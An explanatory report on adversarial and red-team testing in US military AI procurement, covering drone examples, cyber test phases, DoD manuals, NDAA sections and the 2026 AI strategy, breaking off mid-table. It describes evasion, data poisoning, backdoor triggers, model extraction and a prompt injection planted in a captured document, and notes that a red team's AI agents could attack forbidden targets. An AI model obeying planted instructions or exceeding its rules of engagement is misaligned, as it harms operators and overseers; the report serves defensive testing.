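# Adversarial and red-team testing in the acquisition of military AI

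## What is adversarial testing, and where does it fit in buying a weapon?

Adversarial testing evaluates a system by having people attack it as an enemy would. Armed forces have long done this with physical equipment. They shoot at their own armour, jam their own radios and train pilots to fly against their own squadrons in a rival's style. The practice later spread to computer networks, where an authorised group called a red team attacks a system as an adversary would, to find weaknesses before someone hostile does. Artificial intelligence adds another target, because an attacker can sometimes make a model give wrong answers without breaking into anything.

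Most of the public record is American. The US Department of Defense (DoD), commonly called the Pentagon and, since September 2025, also the Department of War, publishes its testing rules, and congressional auditors publish much of what they find when reviewing them. The Pentagon is also buying a great deal of this technology. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, cite a request of about $1.8 billion for AI in fiscal year 2025 and a broader portfolio of $13.4 billion for autonomy and AI in 2026.

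### One drone, four tests

A hypothetical small reconnaissance drone has a camera and an image model that picks out armoured vehicles. The model draws a box around each vehicle in the video, and an operator on the ground decides how to respond.

Testers ordinarily check whether the model works by running it on pictures whose contents they already know. Suppose 200 of 1,000 images show an armoured vehicle, and the model flags 190 images, 180 of them correctly. Its precision, the share of flags that are correct, is 180/190, or about 95%. Its recall, the share of real vehicles it finds, is 180/200, or 90%. It made 30 mistakes in all (10 false flags and 20 missed vehicles), so its accuracy is 97%. A careful tester keeps some of the images away from the developer and adds conditions missing from the training data, such as snow or an unfamiliar type of tank. DoD (2024) asks for both in its manual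 on testing AI, but neither involves anyone trying to make the model fail.

A cyber red team would attack the computers instead of the pictures. It might guess a password on the ground station, get in through a maintenance laptop, and then cut the video feed or replace the model file. The buyer would learn whether an intruder could take the drone away from its crew. The test would not cover an enemy who bolts patterned panels to a tank and never touches the network.

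An opposing force, the people and equipment that act as the enemy in a live or simulated test, would take the drone to a training range, put out inflatable tanks, hide real ones under nets, and jam the satellite navigation and the video link. Testers learn only from this kind of test what an operator does when the picture freezes and half the model's detection boxes are on decoys. But flights are expensive, so the force tries only a handful of tricks on one range in one season. It also tends to pick tricks that fool people, so it may miss patterns that defeat the model but look unremarkable to a human.

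An adversarial machine-learning test attacks the model itself. With a copy of the model, testers can calculate which small changes to an image lower the score for "armoured vehicle" fastest, apply them, and repeat until the model no longer detects the vehicle. They can then print the pattern and fly the drone past it. But the test is narrow. A pattern that works on a stored image may fail when the camera sees it through dust at a steep angle, and the testers may never notice that the server holding the model has no password.

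### Faults that someone is looking for

The performance test differs from the other three in the kind of fault it can find. Suppose that one picture in a million makes the model overlook a tank in plain view. A test on 10,000 randomly chosen pictures has about a 1% chance of including at least one such picture (1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000 ≈ 0.01). If only weather and chance determine which pictures the drone takes, this is a minor concern, because the fault will almost never appear in use either.

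An intelligent opponent searches for a pattern that makes the model fail, rather than choosing one at random, and then paints it on every tank he owns. The failure rate in battle then depends on his skill, his patience and his access to the model, and hardly at all on how rare the fault was in the test set. Many drones are also likely to fail at once, because a pattern that defeats one will probably defeat every other drone running the same model. A random error on one drone, by contrast, is little help in predicting errors on the next.

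Some engineering methods don't fit neatly into either category. Fuzz testing, for example, feeds a system many random and unexpected inputs to see whether it breaks. It is good at finding careless programming, but the inputs aren't chosen to achieve a particular goal, as an enemy's would be.

This also means that when an adversarial test finds nothing, the analyst knows only that this particular team failed to find a weakness with the time and access it had, and a better team might have succeeded. A performance test on representative pictures, by contrast, lets the analyst state an error rate with a margin of error.

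### The basic attacks

Researchers classify attacks on AI mainly by what the attacker tampers with. In an *evasion* attack, the attacker alters an input so that a trained model produces a wrong output. The patterned panels are an evasion attack because they cause the model to label the tank as a lorry but leave the model and the network intact.

*Data poisoning* happens earlier, while the developer is collecting training data. If the drone's maker gathers pictures from public websites, an enemy could upload several thousand photographs of its newest tank captioned as farm machinery. The finished model would then be bad at recognising that tank, and the drone's maker might attribute this to chance.

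A *backdoor*, or trojan, is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Suppose someone at a subcontractor slips in training pictures where every tank with an orange triangle on its side is labelled "empty ground". The model still scores 90% recall on ordinary pictures, because they contain no orange triangles. An attacker can plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data, as here, or by tampering with the model's weights, the numbers it has learned. Developers also often start from a model that somebody else has trained, and Lugo and Davis warn that such weights can carry backdoors or the effects of poisoned data into fielded systems.

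*Extraction* means using queries to recover a model, its training data or other protected information. An enemy who captures one drone could show it 50,000 pictures, record each answer, and train a copy of its model on the results. The copy is useful in itself, and the enemy can also use it to practise evasion in private.

*Prompt injection* applies to language models, so suppose that headquarters uses one to summarise the drone's detections along with captured documents. The enemy leaves behind a document containing an instruction for any AI reading it to report the valley as empty. Language models do not reliably separate the material they are processing from their user's instructions, so the model may follow the enemy's instruction.

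### From requirement to fielding

Each of these tests needs people, money, access and a date, which a weapons programme allocates through a long official process. For a large American weapon, that process starts with a requirement, a statement of what the armed forces need. A new joint requirements process replaced the old one in January 2026, according to the *Policies and Guides Change Log* of the Defense Acquisition University (DAU), which trains the Pentagon's buyers. A requirement to "detect armoured vehicles at two kilometres" gives a red team nothing to work against unless it adds a condition such as "while the enemy uses decoys and camouflage".

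Next, the programme manager, who runs the purchase, sets up a team to plan the tests. It includes testers, future users, intelligence staff and specialists in fields such as cyber and AI. The team writes the test master plan, which sets out what testers will examine, when, with what resources and for which decision. Under DoD's (2024) manual on test plans, a major programme needs the plan for Milestone A, the decision to begin maturing the technology. The team updates it for Milestone B, which opens full engineering development, and for Milestone C, which allows low-rate production. The plan must list the threat systems, targets and budget for the tests, and DAU's *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)* includes cybersecurity test objectives in the plan's minimum contents. If the plan omits an attack, testers will probably have no range time or money to try it.

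An early version of the plan also goes to companies with the request for proposals, before any contract exists. This may be the easiest time to help a future red team. DoD tells programmes to write contracts that give testers access to the contractor's facilities and development networks, documentation of the data behind any AI algorithm, and the contractor's plans for fixing problems that government testers find. If the drone's contract leaves this out, the testers may later have to attack the model from outside, one query at a time, and they will struggle to trace a mislabelled photograph back to its source.

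The next stage is developmental testing. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes it in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) as work by contractors and the government to give feedback on a design before initial production or deployment. An adversarial test has the most influence at this stage. If printed panels defeat the drone's model, the developer can retrain it or add a thermal camera to the daylight one.

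Operational testing assesses whether the system is fit for combat. Independent government testers run it with trained operators and, where relevant, the people who would defend the network in wartime. The contractor's employees may take part only in roles they would have in real operations. By this stage the drones are production models or close to it, so adding a thermal camera would mean changing the airframe, the contract and the budget. DoD (2024) acknowledges this problem in its instruction on operational testing, which calls for testing under realistic conditions early in the programme, when redesign is cheaper and technically easier.

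Practice seems to lag behind. GAO found that the Pentagon has traditionally started testing only once requirements and design were sufficiently settled. Its auditors saw no evidence in eight selected programmes' documents that the programmes had implemented early tester involvement and repeated rounds of testing. The sample was small, and the auditors were reading plans for testing in general, without focusing on attacks on AI. The findings still suggest that many red teams will start work when the hardware is close to final.

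The production decision follows operational testing. A major programme may not go beyond low-rate production until the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, has reported to the Secretary of Defense and Congress. The report does not have to be favourable, so officials can still buy a thousand drones after reading that they are easy to fool. The director's office approves test plans for major systems and directly supervises the programmes on its oversight list, which numbered 173 in 2025 according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). For a programme not on that list, the official who makes the milestone decisions also approves the test plan.

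Part of an AI system's design can still change after fielding, the delivery of the system to military units. The drone's camera is fixed by then, but its model is software, and a developer can retrain it and send out a new version. A late adversarial test can therefore still influence the design. But a retrained model is in effect a new model and has to be tested again, since it may resist the earlier panels and be fooled by a different pattern. For this reason, DoD tells testers to plan more flexible follow-on testing for AI systems and other systems that change quickly.

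### Three routes with different clocks

The sequence above is the *major capability* pathway, the usual route for large and complex weapons, though some programmes follow a different sequence. This pathway requires an independent operational test before full-rate production, and it is slow. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) puts the average time for major programmes to deliver a capability at more than 12 years.

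The *middle tier* is for rapid prototyping and rapid fielding. The Pentagon intends programmes to finish it within five years, and rapid fielding programmes aim to start production within six months. An operational demonstration replaces the initial operational test, but testers must run it to the same standard if the system will go straight into service.

The *software* pathway requires a first working version within a year of the programme committing its funds, and new capabilities at least every year after that. Independent testers follow the developer's tests as their resources allow, and the depth of operational testing for each release depends on how critical that release is to the mission.

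Under these time limits, rapid fielding in the middle tier gives independent testers the least time before production. Six months is short even for a conventional test, and a red team also has to obtain the model, study it and build an attack. The pathway's designers presumably had in mind products that already work, but GAO found that 18 of the 40 programmes that entered the middle tier between 2018 and 2025 did so with immature technology. Staff at the operational test office, which had just lost much of its workforce, also told GAO they were concerned that the services could use the pathway to avoid certain tests, though they were describing a possibility rather than a documented case.

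Software testers may have even less time per release, but they get another chance with the next one. A single weapon can also use more than one pathway. The drone's airframe might go through the major pathway while its image model goes through the software pathway, with a new version every few months. A test team would then have to keep up with both. These timetables may tighten further because in November 2025 the Secretary of Defense ordered the department to reduce test oversight and streamline its test requirements.

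## How does a red team test a weapon's cyber defences?

Much of the work in a cyber red-team test comes before the attack, when testers have to learn what the system does, which parts an enemy could reach, and which failures would matter in combat. The Department of Defense's *Cybersecurity Test and Evaluation Guidebook* (2020) divided the job into six phases: two of analysis, two of testing during development and two of operational testing. The Pentagon has since dropped the numbering, but its current rules still call for all six kinds of work.

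### Deciding what to attack

A cyber working group does the analysis. It brings together the lead tester, security and software engineers, an intelligence specialist, independent operational testers, and people who will operate and maintain the system. At first the group has access only to documents.

In the first phase, *understanding the cyber requirements*, the group asks whether a test could show that the system meets each requirement. A requirement to "resist cyber attack" fails that check. *Assessing DoD Mission Resilience* (Standard, 2025), a presentation by a Pentagon cyber test official, gives better examples for an imaginary fleet of emergency vehicles. When a vehicle's communications equipment detects a compromise, it must switch to a limited mode within 60 seconds. In that mode, it must keep sending the vehicle's location with a delay of no more than 10 seconds. The group's findings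 go into the test master plan and the contract, so they affect what the developer has to build and prove.

A requirement can include a number and still not be testable. In the same example, the equipment must detect suspected attacks with 95% accuracy. If one message in a thousand is hostile, a detector that never raises an alarm is 99.9% accurate. Testers would need separate limits for missed attacks and false alarms.

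The second phase maps the *attack surface*, meaning every route by which an attacker could reach the system, including radio links, maintenance ports, suppliers and people. Government and contractor testers work from design drawings, component lists and supplier records. They diagram the routes to decide what to test first. Standard's example scores each route from 1 to 5 for technical feasibility and again for the enemy's ability to use it. The vehicle's internal data network, called a CAN bus, scores 4 and 5 because it cannot check where a message came from. The USB ports score 1 for feasibility, because they have been disabled and filled with epoxy, but 4 for the enemy's ability. The suppliers of the communications equipment score 5 on both.

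A *mission-based risk assessment* then ranks possible attacks by their effect on the mission. The Department of War's *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026), the manual that now governs cyber testing during development, requires this assessment to include a collaborative wargame. People playing attackers and defenders work with operators and design engineers to choose a mission, trace attack paths through the design and estimate the harm from each. One method is the cyber table top, which the Pentagon first set out in 2018 and updated in its *DoW Cyber Table Top Guide* (2026).

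The mix of people matters because an engineer may rate a flaw in a maintenance log as trivial until an operator explains that nobody flies without the log. The group produces detailed attack scenarios, a ranked list of potential vulnerabilities, and recommended fixes and tests. The results may guide later testing but must not limit it, which is sensible because a wargame covers only the attacks its participants thought of.

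### Attacking while the design can still change

In the third phase, *cooperative vulnerability identification*, contractor and government testers look for weaknesses with the developer's help. They scan for known flaws, check configurations and analyse code. Their access depends on the contract and can include laboratories, digital copies of the system and sometimes source code. They record each weakness and its severity, the developer decides what to change, and the testers check that the fix works.

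In the fourth phase, *adversarial developmental testing*, a combined contractor and government team attacks the functions the mission depends on. Rules of engagement list the targets it may and may not attack. The team often works on a cyber range, a closed network that imitates the real one, or on equipment it can restore afterwards. It records its attack route and tools, what the defences detected, and the effect on the system. Officials use the results to decide what design changes to make, whether to accept the product from the contractor, and whether the system is ready for operational testing.

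These attacks are milder than real ones. The Department of War wants testers to use adversarial tactics collaboratively at this stage, to get the most out of limited test time. Teams on a closed range also don't have to be accredited red teams. A system that withstands these attacks has passed a useful engineering test, but it may not have been tested against a realistic enemy.

### Measuring damage to the mission

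Independent operational testers run the last two phases. The fifth phase is the *cooperative assessment*, formally the cooperative vulnerability and penetration assessment. With the programme's help, the testers examine the system in its operational setting and combine their findings with data from earlier tests. They record the system's vulnerabilities and how well it withstands attack. They also use the findings as reconnaissance for the final attack and to help decide its scope. This makes a short test more realistic, because a foreign intelligence service might spend years studying the same system.

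In the *adversarial assessment*, the sixth phase, a red team attacks a trained unit that is using the system to carry out its mission. The team starts with whatever access the enemy it portrays could plausibly obtain, and network defenders try to stop it. In its guidance, the Pentagon's operational test office told testers to examine attack paths, evaluate the defenders and identify any loss of critical operational capability (DOT&E, 2018). The results inform a judgement, given to officials before full-rate production, on whether the system is fit for combat.

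Testers measure how an attack affects the mission because breaking into a network is a poor guide to harm. A red team may take over a server that the unit can do without, or change one coordinate that would send a shell to the wrong village. Operators may also be able to work around the damage with a voice radio and a paper map, but testers won't know until the operators have to try.

Authorisation to operate is an even weaker guide to a system's security. Before a system can operate, an authorising official must accept its security risks, a decision based largely on checks that the required protections are in place. *Cyber Testing* (Standard, 2021) reports that red teams in operational tests showed that authorised systems were vulnerable, typically to low-level tactics.

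The Department of Defense manual *Realistic Full Spectrum Survivability and Lethality Testing* (2024) sets the current rules for the operational phases, and the operational test office's cyber guidebook of February 2025 adds practical guidance. Testers must base the threats on the latest intelligence and choose ones that the system could face during its expected service life. The manual's examples include AI-based threats. Cyber defenders and trained operators must take part.

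Three groups of measures apply:

- *Prevent* covers whether users, defenders and the system itself can detect, identify and respond to a threat, and whether they can keep it from doing harm.
- *Mitigate* covers the weaknesses that testers find across the whole mission, including in supporting systems, and how far people can limit the effects.
- *Recover* covers restoration during the mission and after it, the incident response plan, and the ability to adapt so that the same attack does less damage next time.

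The manual cancelled an April 2018 memorandum that had directed operational testers to carry out both a cooperative and an adversarial assessment of every acquisition programme. It also put cyber attack in the same framework as missiles, jamming and chemical weapons, so testers can combine threats, for example by jamming a unit's radio while an intruder deletes its maps. But the manual loosened the rule on repeating adversarial tests, which now depends on the acquisition pathway. Programmes must repeat cooperative tests for each acquisition decision. Both assessments survive in practice, and the *Cyber Handbook* (2025) from OPTEVFOR, the US Navy's operational test force, still provides for them.

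### An attack through a truck's data cable

Standard's 2025 example includes an attack that cuts off the navigation data to a vehicle's display. Suppose the reconnaissance drone's ground station sits in a truck with the same communications equipment. The truck's CAN bus connects to a gateway, which handles communications and passes data to the operator's terminal.

The red team plays a saboteur who had ten minutes alone with the truck during maintenance. If fitting a real device is too risky, the test controllers can issue a *white card*, which credits the team with a step it hasn't carried out. The test report has to disclose this, because a simulated break-in is weaker evidence than a real one.

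Once connected, the device sends correctly formatted messages over the bus. The gateway accepts them because nothing on the bus can verify who sent them. The messages carry malicious code into the gateway, and the code cuts off the navigation data to the terminal. The operator still sees live video, with accurate boxes around the enemy's tanks, but no longer knows where the tanks are, so the artillery can't fire at them.

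The testers first run the exercise without an attack to get a baseline, then repeat it under attack. If the crew reports usable locations for 18 of 20 enemy vehicles in the baseline run and 7 of 20 under attack, the mission effect is a fall from 90% to 35%.

The testers can see why from the timeline. The red team cuts the data at 10:00. At 10:04 the operator notices the loss and blames poor satellite reception. Network defenders recognise an attack at 10:26, isolate the malicious device and code at 10:31 and restore the full display at 10:44.

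The standard requires equipment to try automatically to restore full function within 15 minutes of dealing with a compromise. In this case recovery took 13 minutes from isolation, which meets the limit, but the crew was without locations for 44 minutes. The 60-second limit for switching to limited mode also excludes any time before the equipment detects a problem. A crew whose equipment meets both requirements could still lose the battle, which is a good reason to measure the effect on the mission as well.

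The testers should run the attack again once a fix is in place, whether the fix is a gateway that authenticates messages or a handheld navigation receiver and an hour of training.

### From six phases to a cycle

Standard's 2025 slides included the line "No more six phases", and the manual that took effect in February 2026 describes a repeating cycle in which testers plan, prepare, execute, evaluate and report. The change is smaller than the slogan suggests. The 2020 guidebook already called for programmes to repeat phases when the design or the threat changed, and CSIAC (2023), a Pentagon information centre for cybersecurity, presented slides that matched the planned process to the old phases. Still, a cycle suits software that changes every few months, whereas the old sequence closely followed the milestones of large weapons programmes.

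The manual also lists 26 types of test to choose from, from penetration tests to attacks on the "software factory" where a developer writes and assembles code. Testers can mix cooperative and adversarial methods in one event, which is called purple teaming.

The bigger change is probably in what programmes can refuse. Standard's 2021 slides list excuses that operational testers collected in about 2017 and 2018 from programmes trying to avoid cyber tests. Some programmes said the rules were "only a guidebook". Others pointed out that the test wasn't in their contract or test plan, or that they already had authorisation to operate.

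The Department of War now requires cyber developmental testing before every authorisation decision, and the programme manager must give the authorising official all current results. The working group must ensure that the contract includes cyber testing, and the government must at least observe all of the contractor's cyber tests. Testers may not leave out a component because they know it will fail. The rules also cover prototypes and changes to systems already in service.

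The test team can recommend sending a vulnerable product back to the contractor, but the programme manager decides what to do. Planners must identify any test teams that are in short supply.

### What carries over to AI

The 2026 manual includes AI in its list of attack surfaces and tells the working group to consider poisoned training data and model parameters, altered analytics, model extraction and "other attacks". It doesn't name evasion, though "other attacks" could include it. Standard's slides gave August 2025 as the planned date for an online appendix on cyber testing of AI-enabled systems. DoD has a separate manual on operational testing of such systems.

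The two analysis phases also work well for AI if the group defines the attack surface broadly enough. For the drone's image model, the attack surface includes the websites that supplied training pictures, the subcontractor that labelled them, and anything the enemy can place in front of the camera. The mission-based risk assessment needs little change beyond including a machine-learning specialist.

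The final measure also applies here. If patterned panels on the tanks cut the number of vehicles the crew reports from 18 to 7, the commander loses as much information as in the gateway attack. Testers can compare the two results, and a programme manager can compare the cost of fixing each vulnerability.

Many attacks on AI also pass through ordinary computers. An intruder has to break into a computer before replacing the model file, stealing the weights or tampering with stored training data, so the whole cyber sequence applies. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), part of a study for the US Air Force, calls strong cyber defence the first line of defence against many, and probably most, adversarial attacks. It also says testers should directly attack the AI component's availability, integrity and confidentiality. The first point is persuasive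 for theft and tampering, but cyber defence does little against painted tanks, because a reconnaissance camera has to take in whatever the enemy puts in front of it.

Other parts of the sequence have no good counterpart:

- **Scanning for known flaws.** Testers can compare a software version with the National Vulnerability Database, a public catalogue of weaknesses. A weakness spread across millions of learned weights has no faulty line of code to match, so testers usually have to search each model afresh.
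- **Catching the intruder.** Panels on a tank involve no break-in, so network defenders have nothing to find in their logs. Someone would have to notice the failure through a second sensor or a suspicious operator.
- **Restoring a clean copy.** After the gateway attack, defenders can reload trusted software. Reloading the drone's image model brings back the same weights with the same blind spot. If a supplier delivered the model with a backdoor, the buyer never had a clean copy.
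- **Checking one repair.** A software patch usually changes a small part of a program, and testers can concentrate on that part. A retrained model needs the whole round of tests again.

Poisoned data falls between these cases. Testers can use ordinary cyber methods to attack the computers that store the data, but an enemy can also poison it without breaking in, by posting false captions on a public website. To find hidden threats in software, the manual suggests, among other methods, automated fuzzing to set off concealed triggers, but random inputs are unlikely to include a trigger such as an orange triangle on the side of a tank.

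### Portraying an attacker who uses AI

An adversarial assessment is only as good as its imitation of the enemy. Attackers can now hand much of the work of an intrusion to AI agents, which can make even familiar attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent.

Red teams were already beating authorised systems with simple tactics. Cheap automation lets more attackers use those tactics and lets each of them try more often. A small human team with two weeks on site can portray a skilled intruder reasonably well, but it will struggle to portray software that tries every exposed service day and night for months. If intelligence suggests that an enemy would use such software, a red team without comparable tools isn't threat-representative, however talented its members are.

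Speed also affects the measurements. In the truck example, defenders took 26 minutes to recognise one attack. An automated attacker could use that time to open a second route and return as soon as the display came back. Testers should therefore attack again during recovery, and count the unit as recovered only when it can keep working under attack. The 2026 manual already tells developmental testers to assess several vulnerabilities exploited at once. Old results will probably go out of date faster, and the manual treats new attack methods as a reason to reassess a system's risks.

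A red team that uses its own AI agents also runs the risk that one will attack a forbidden target before a controller can stop it. A closed range contains that danger but usually lacks the real unit, its defenders and its mission. One compromise would be to let the agents search for attack routes on the range, then have human operators use the successful ones against the unit. The test would benefit from the agents' wide search but lose much of their speed, and the test report should say so.

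## What do the rules require when the weapon contains AI?

Manual 5000.101, which DoD issued in December 2024, covers operational and survivability testing of systems that contain AI. It explicitly mentions evasion, which the Pentagon's cyber manual does not. It applies on every acquisition pathway and to highly classified programmes, but only a few of its lines concern attacks.

### The attacks on the list

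Survivability testing examines whether a system and its users can keep fighting under enemy attack. When the system contains AI, paragraph 3.4 of the manual requires this testing to "include counter-AI techniques, data poisoning, interrogation, evasion, and extraction". Testers must also consider the additional ways to attack the system through its data, model and sensors. A programme that tested an AI-enabled drone only against missiles and jamming would break the rule.

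Loose definitions and omissions in the manual's glossary make the list weaker than it looks. The glossary defines evasion broadly, as a deliberate attempt to deceive an AI system, which covers both panels and decoys. Its definition of data poisoning sensibly includes tampering with the test data, since an enemy who corrupts the test set can make a bad model look good. But it defines extraction as retrieving information from data with AI techniques, which describes ordinary data processing better than theft. It defines interrogation as querying an AI system to obtain information or responses, which every user does. The context shows that DoD meant attacks in both cases, but a programme short of money could exploit the loose wording. The glossary has no entry for counter-AI techniques, and the manual never mentions backdoors. A backdoor planted through training data would count as poisoning,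 but one planted by editing the model's weights does not clearly fit anywhere on the list.

Testers must evaluate the model as part of the complete system, with its operators and other components, but tests of the model by itself "may include" its performance under attack. Cost would favour the opposite rule, because altering images in a laboratory is far cheaper than flying over a range. A programme could skip the laboratory search for patterns that fool the model and go straight to flight tests with whatever patterns it already had.

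### Access, and data kept back

The programme manager must give testers access to the training data, the model's technical specifications and the trained model itself. The manual relies on the contract to secure this access, but the testing organisations only "work with the program manager to inform" the contract's terms. If the signed contract leaves out the model's weights, the manager must still provide them to the testers, but the company has no obligation to supply them.

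The manual also divides the data into four sets. The developer fits the model on a training set and tunes it on a validation set. The developer and the testers share a test set so that both measure the same thing. Only the testers have access to the fourth, independent set, which shares no examples with the others and includes conditions that were not in the training data. The programme manager and the testers together appoint a trusted agent, who helps build and maintain the test data.

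If the drone's model finds 90% of vehicles in the shared set and 70% in the independent one, either the developer has tuned the model to the shared pictures or the independent ones are harder. The testers can look at the pictures to see which. According to the manual, the independent set should grow. This helps keep it useful, because every result that reaches the developer reveals a little about its contents.

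This rule reserves data but does not mention methods of attack. A developer who knows which panels will appear on the range can train the model to pass against only those panels.

### How much testing is enough?

The manual sets no pass mark, so any threshold has to come from the programme's own requirements. Test plans must include measures such as accuracy, precision and recall, and the manual gives robustness against adversarial inputs as an example of something to evaluate. It does not name a red team or specify how skilled the attackers should be, how much they should know about the model, or how long they should have. A programme could include evasion by giving a specialist team the model's weights and two months, or by taping a single printed pattern to a lorry for an afternoon.

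Programmes have similar freedom after fielding. Each must write down what will trigger new testing, and its test plans must include when and how often developers retrain the model. For a drone that receives a new image model every month, the trigger could be every retraining or only a change of camera. Testing after every retraining might cost too much unless testers automate the attacks, and the manual calls for them to automate as much as possible.

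For programmes on the oversight list, the director of the operational test office can approve exceptions to all of these requirements. The manual does not name anyone who can do so for other programmes.

### The AI that the manual leaves out

Manual 5000.101 focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples such as pictures marked "tank" or "lorry". It "does not apply to reinforcement learning, generative AI, and other advanced types of AI". In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and error to earn a reward. Engineers might use it to teach a drone to dodge. Generative AI includes language models, such as one that summarises the drone's reports at headquarters. DoD plans to extend the manual once test procedures for these technologies mature.

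The exclusion is understandable, because a picture of a tank has one right label, whereas forty intelligence reports have many acceptable summaries, and an attacker can type anything into a language model. But it means that the detailed rules do not cover the kind of AI that the department is now most eager to adopt. It also fits poorly with another paragraph of the same manual, which requires test plans to account for hallucinations, a fault mainly associated with generative models. Some systems also combine different kinds of AI. A drone, for example, might use a supervised image model and a flight controller trained by reinforcement learning. The manual requires testers to consider every model in a system and their combined results, but it does not explain what to do when one of the models is outside its scope.

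Other guidance partly fills the gap. The 2026 cyber manual, which refers to poisoned data and model extraction, still applies. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers testing during development, and another Department of Defense guidebook (2025) does the same for autonomous systems. But manuals set out what the department requires, while guidebooks explain how to do it, according to slides from CSIAC (2025). The old excuse that the rules are "only a guidebook" therefore still partly holds for generative AI.

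The manual may soon change, because the operational test office (DOT&E) said in March 2026 that it would overhaul its manuals. At the end of that month, DOT&E's web page *DoDI 5000.98 and DoDM Information* still presented the 2024 set, including the one on AI. The manual was therefore probably in force in the spring, but the public record does not show whether it still is.

### The autonomous weapons directive

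Directive 3000.09 covers weapons that can select or engage targets with some degree of autonomy. The Pentagon issued it in 2012 and last revised it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Policy on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The directive probably wouldn't cover an unarmed reconnaissance drone, but it would cover the same airframe if it had a warhead and could home in on what its image model finds.

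The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) requires realistic developmental and operational testing of these weapons. The tests must give sufficient confidence that the weapon will work as expected against an adaptive enemy using practicable countermeasures. After later changes, the programme must retest the weapon to check that critical safety features still work. Senior officials must also approve many autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding, though the Deputy Secretary can waive that review for urgent military need.

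The directive's requirement is vaguer than the one in Manual 5000.101, because it neither lists the attacks nor puts a number on "sufficient confidence". It also covers more weapons, because it depends on what the weapon does rather than how its model learned. A missile that uses reinforcement learning is outside the manual's scope, but its makers still have to show that it works against an enemy who fights back.

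The U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1061*, part of the annual defence authorisation act, now requires the Secretary to notify the defence committees within 30 days of any waiver under the directive. The notice must give the reason for the waiver, the weapon concerned and how long the waiver is expected to last.

### What Congress wrote into law

The same act deals with AI security in several other provisions. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) gave the department 180 days, until 16 June 2026, to produce a security policy for all its AI. The policy must cover model tampering, extraction, supply-chain attacks and prompt injection. It must also cover jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions, and serialization attacks, which hide malicious code in a model's file so that the code runs when someone loads the model. The policy must include standards for testing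 that protect AI against "corruption and unauthorized manipulation". A report on current practice and its gaps was due to the armed services committees by 31 August 2026. The section does not require anyone to publish the policy or the report, so outsiders cannot easily check whether the department met the deadlines.

Section 1512 lists prompt injection and jailbreaks, which matter mostly for generative AI, but leaves out evasion. The manual names evasion and excludes generative AI. Because Congress's list is open-ended, the department could add evasion to its policy, but it is not required to.

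*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), also from the U.S. Congress, calls for a security framework for the AI the department buys, including its weights, training data and source code, and for contract rules that make suppliers follow the framework. It lists risks including poisoned data, tampering and theft. Red teams could use such a framework to argue for access to a supplier's records, though the section is mostly about guarding models and has little on attacking them in tests. It also orders the Secretary to weigh the benefit of each added security requirement against the drawbacks of slowing AI development, so a programme that objects to a requirement as too slow has some support in the law.

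*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025) comes closest to imposing a general duty to assess models. In it, the U.S. Congress created a team under the department's chief AI officer, which must ensure that major AI systems have been assessed by 2028 and which disbands by 2030. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, says the assessment framework covers testing and security, but suspects that in practice it will put less weight on safety than the statute's wording implies. The two-year wait is also long, given that the department wants new models in service within a month.

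### Thirty days to deploy

The Department of War (2026) issued an AI strategy on 9 January. In it, Secretary Pete Hegseth directed the chief AI officer to arrange deliveries so that the latest models can be "deployed within 30 days of public release", and made this "a primary procurement criterion" for future models. He also ordered the department to eliminate "blockers to data sharing, Authorizations to Operate (ATOs), test and evaluation and certification". A Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly under the research and engineering chief, has "authority to waive non-statutory requirements".

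The phrase about blockers could refer to obstacles to testing, such as a shortage of range time, and removing those would mean more tests. *Governance as a “Blocker” (2026)*, a legal commentary on the strategy, instead interprets the phrase as treating testing itself as the obstacle. The rest of Hegseth's sentence supports this interpretation, because it continues with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding". He used a similar phrase when he presented the strategy, calling barriers to testing and other processes "operational risks", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

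Hegseth argues that military AI is a race, that commercial models improve too quickly for the armed forces to use ones that are months or years old, and that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He wants to give operators AI, gather their comments within days, and update it faster than an enemy can adapt. GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* reports that Emil Michael, who runs research and engineering, also says the department has historically failed to use AI to its full potential. One of the strategy's projects, Swarm Forge, resembles adversarial testing, as it has elite units try out ways of fighting "with and against AI-enabled capabilities".

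Delaying a new model for red-team testing can leave a worse one in use. Suppose the drone's current model misses 20 of 200 vehicles and a new one misses 10, but the new model might have a weakness that an enemy could use to make it miss 150. If *p* is the chance that the enemy finds and uses the weakness in the time that testing would have taken, the new model misses 10 + 140*p* vehicles on average, which is better than 20 as long as *p* is below about 7%. This calculation favors testing somewhat, because it assumes that the tests would find the weakness and that the old model has no such flaw. A few weeks of testing are therefore worth the delay if enemies find weaknesses quickly or already have a copy of the model, but not if they are slow to find them.

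Operators will report that the drone misses tanks in fog, but their feedback won't reveal *p*, because they will seldom encounter a pattern that an enemy is saving for the first day of a war.

Critics mainly reply that more speed need not mean less oversight. *Governance as a “Blocker”* argues that the strategy turns oversight from a baseline into a negotiable exception. The commentary also argues that the strategy's contract language, which demands the right to "any lawful use" of a model, moves responsibility for managing risk from the supplier to the government. If that is right, the government needs to do more testing of its own. In a June letter to Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how the department would limit the risks of any rule change that compressed testing, and warned that enemies could manipulate "hastily fielded systems".

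A defence official told NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that a human operator always remains in the loop. This gives some protection against a false alarm, since the operator can look at the box on the screen and see that it marks a barn. It gives much less protection against a missed tank, because no box appears and nothing prompts the operator to look.

### Which rules could the board set aside?

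The board can waive only what statute does not require, so the protection of each rule depends on where it is written.

| Requirement | Source | Who could set it aside |
|---|---|---|
| Operational test before a major programme goes beyond low-rate production | Statute | Congress, by changing the law |
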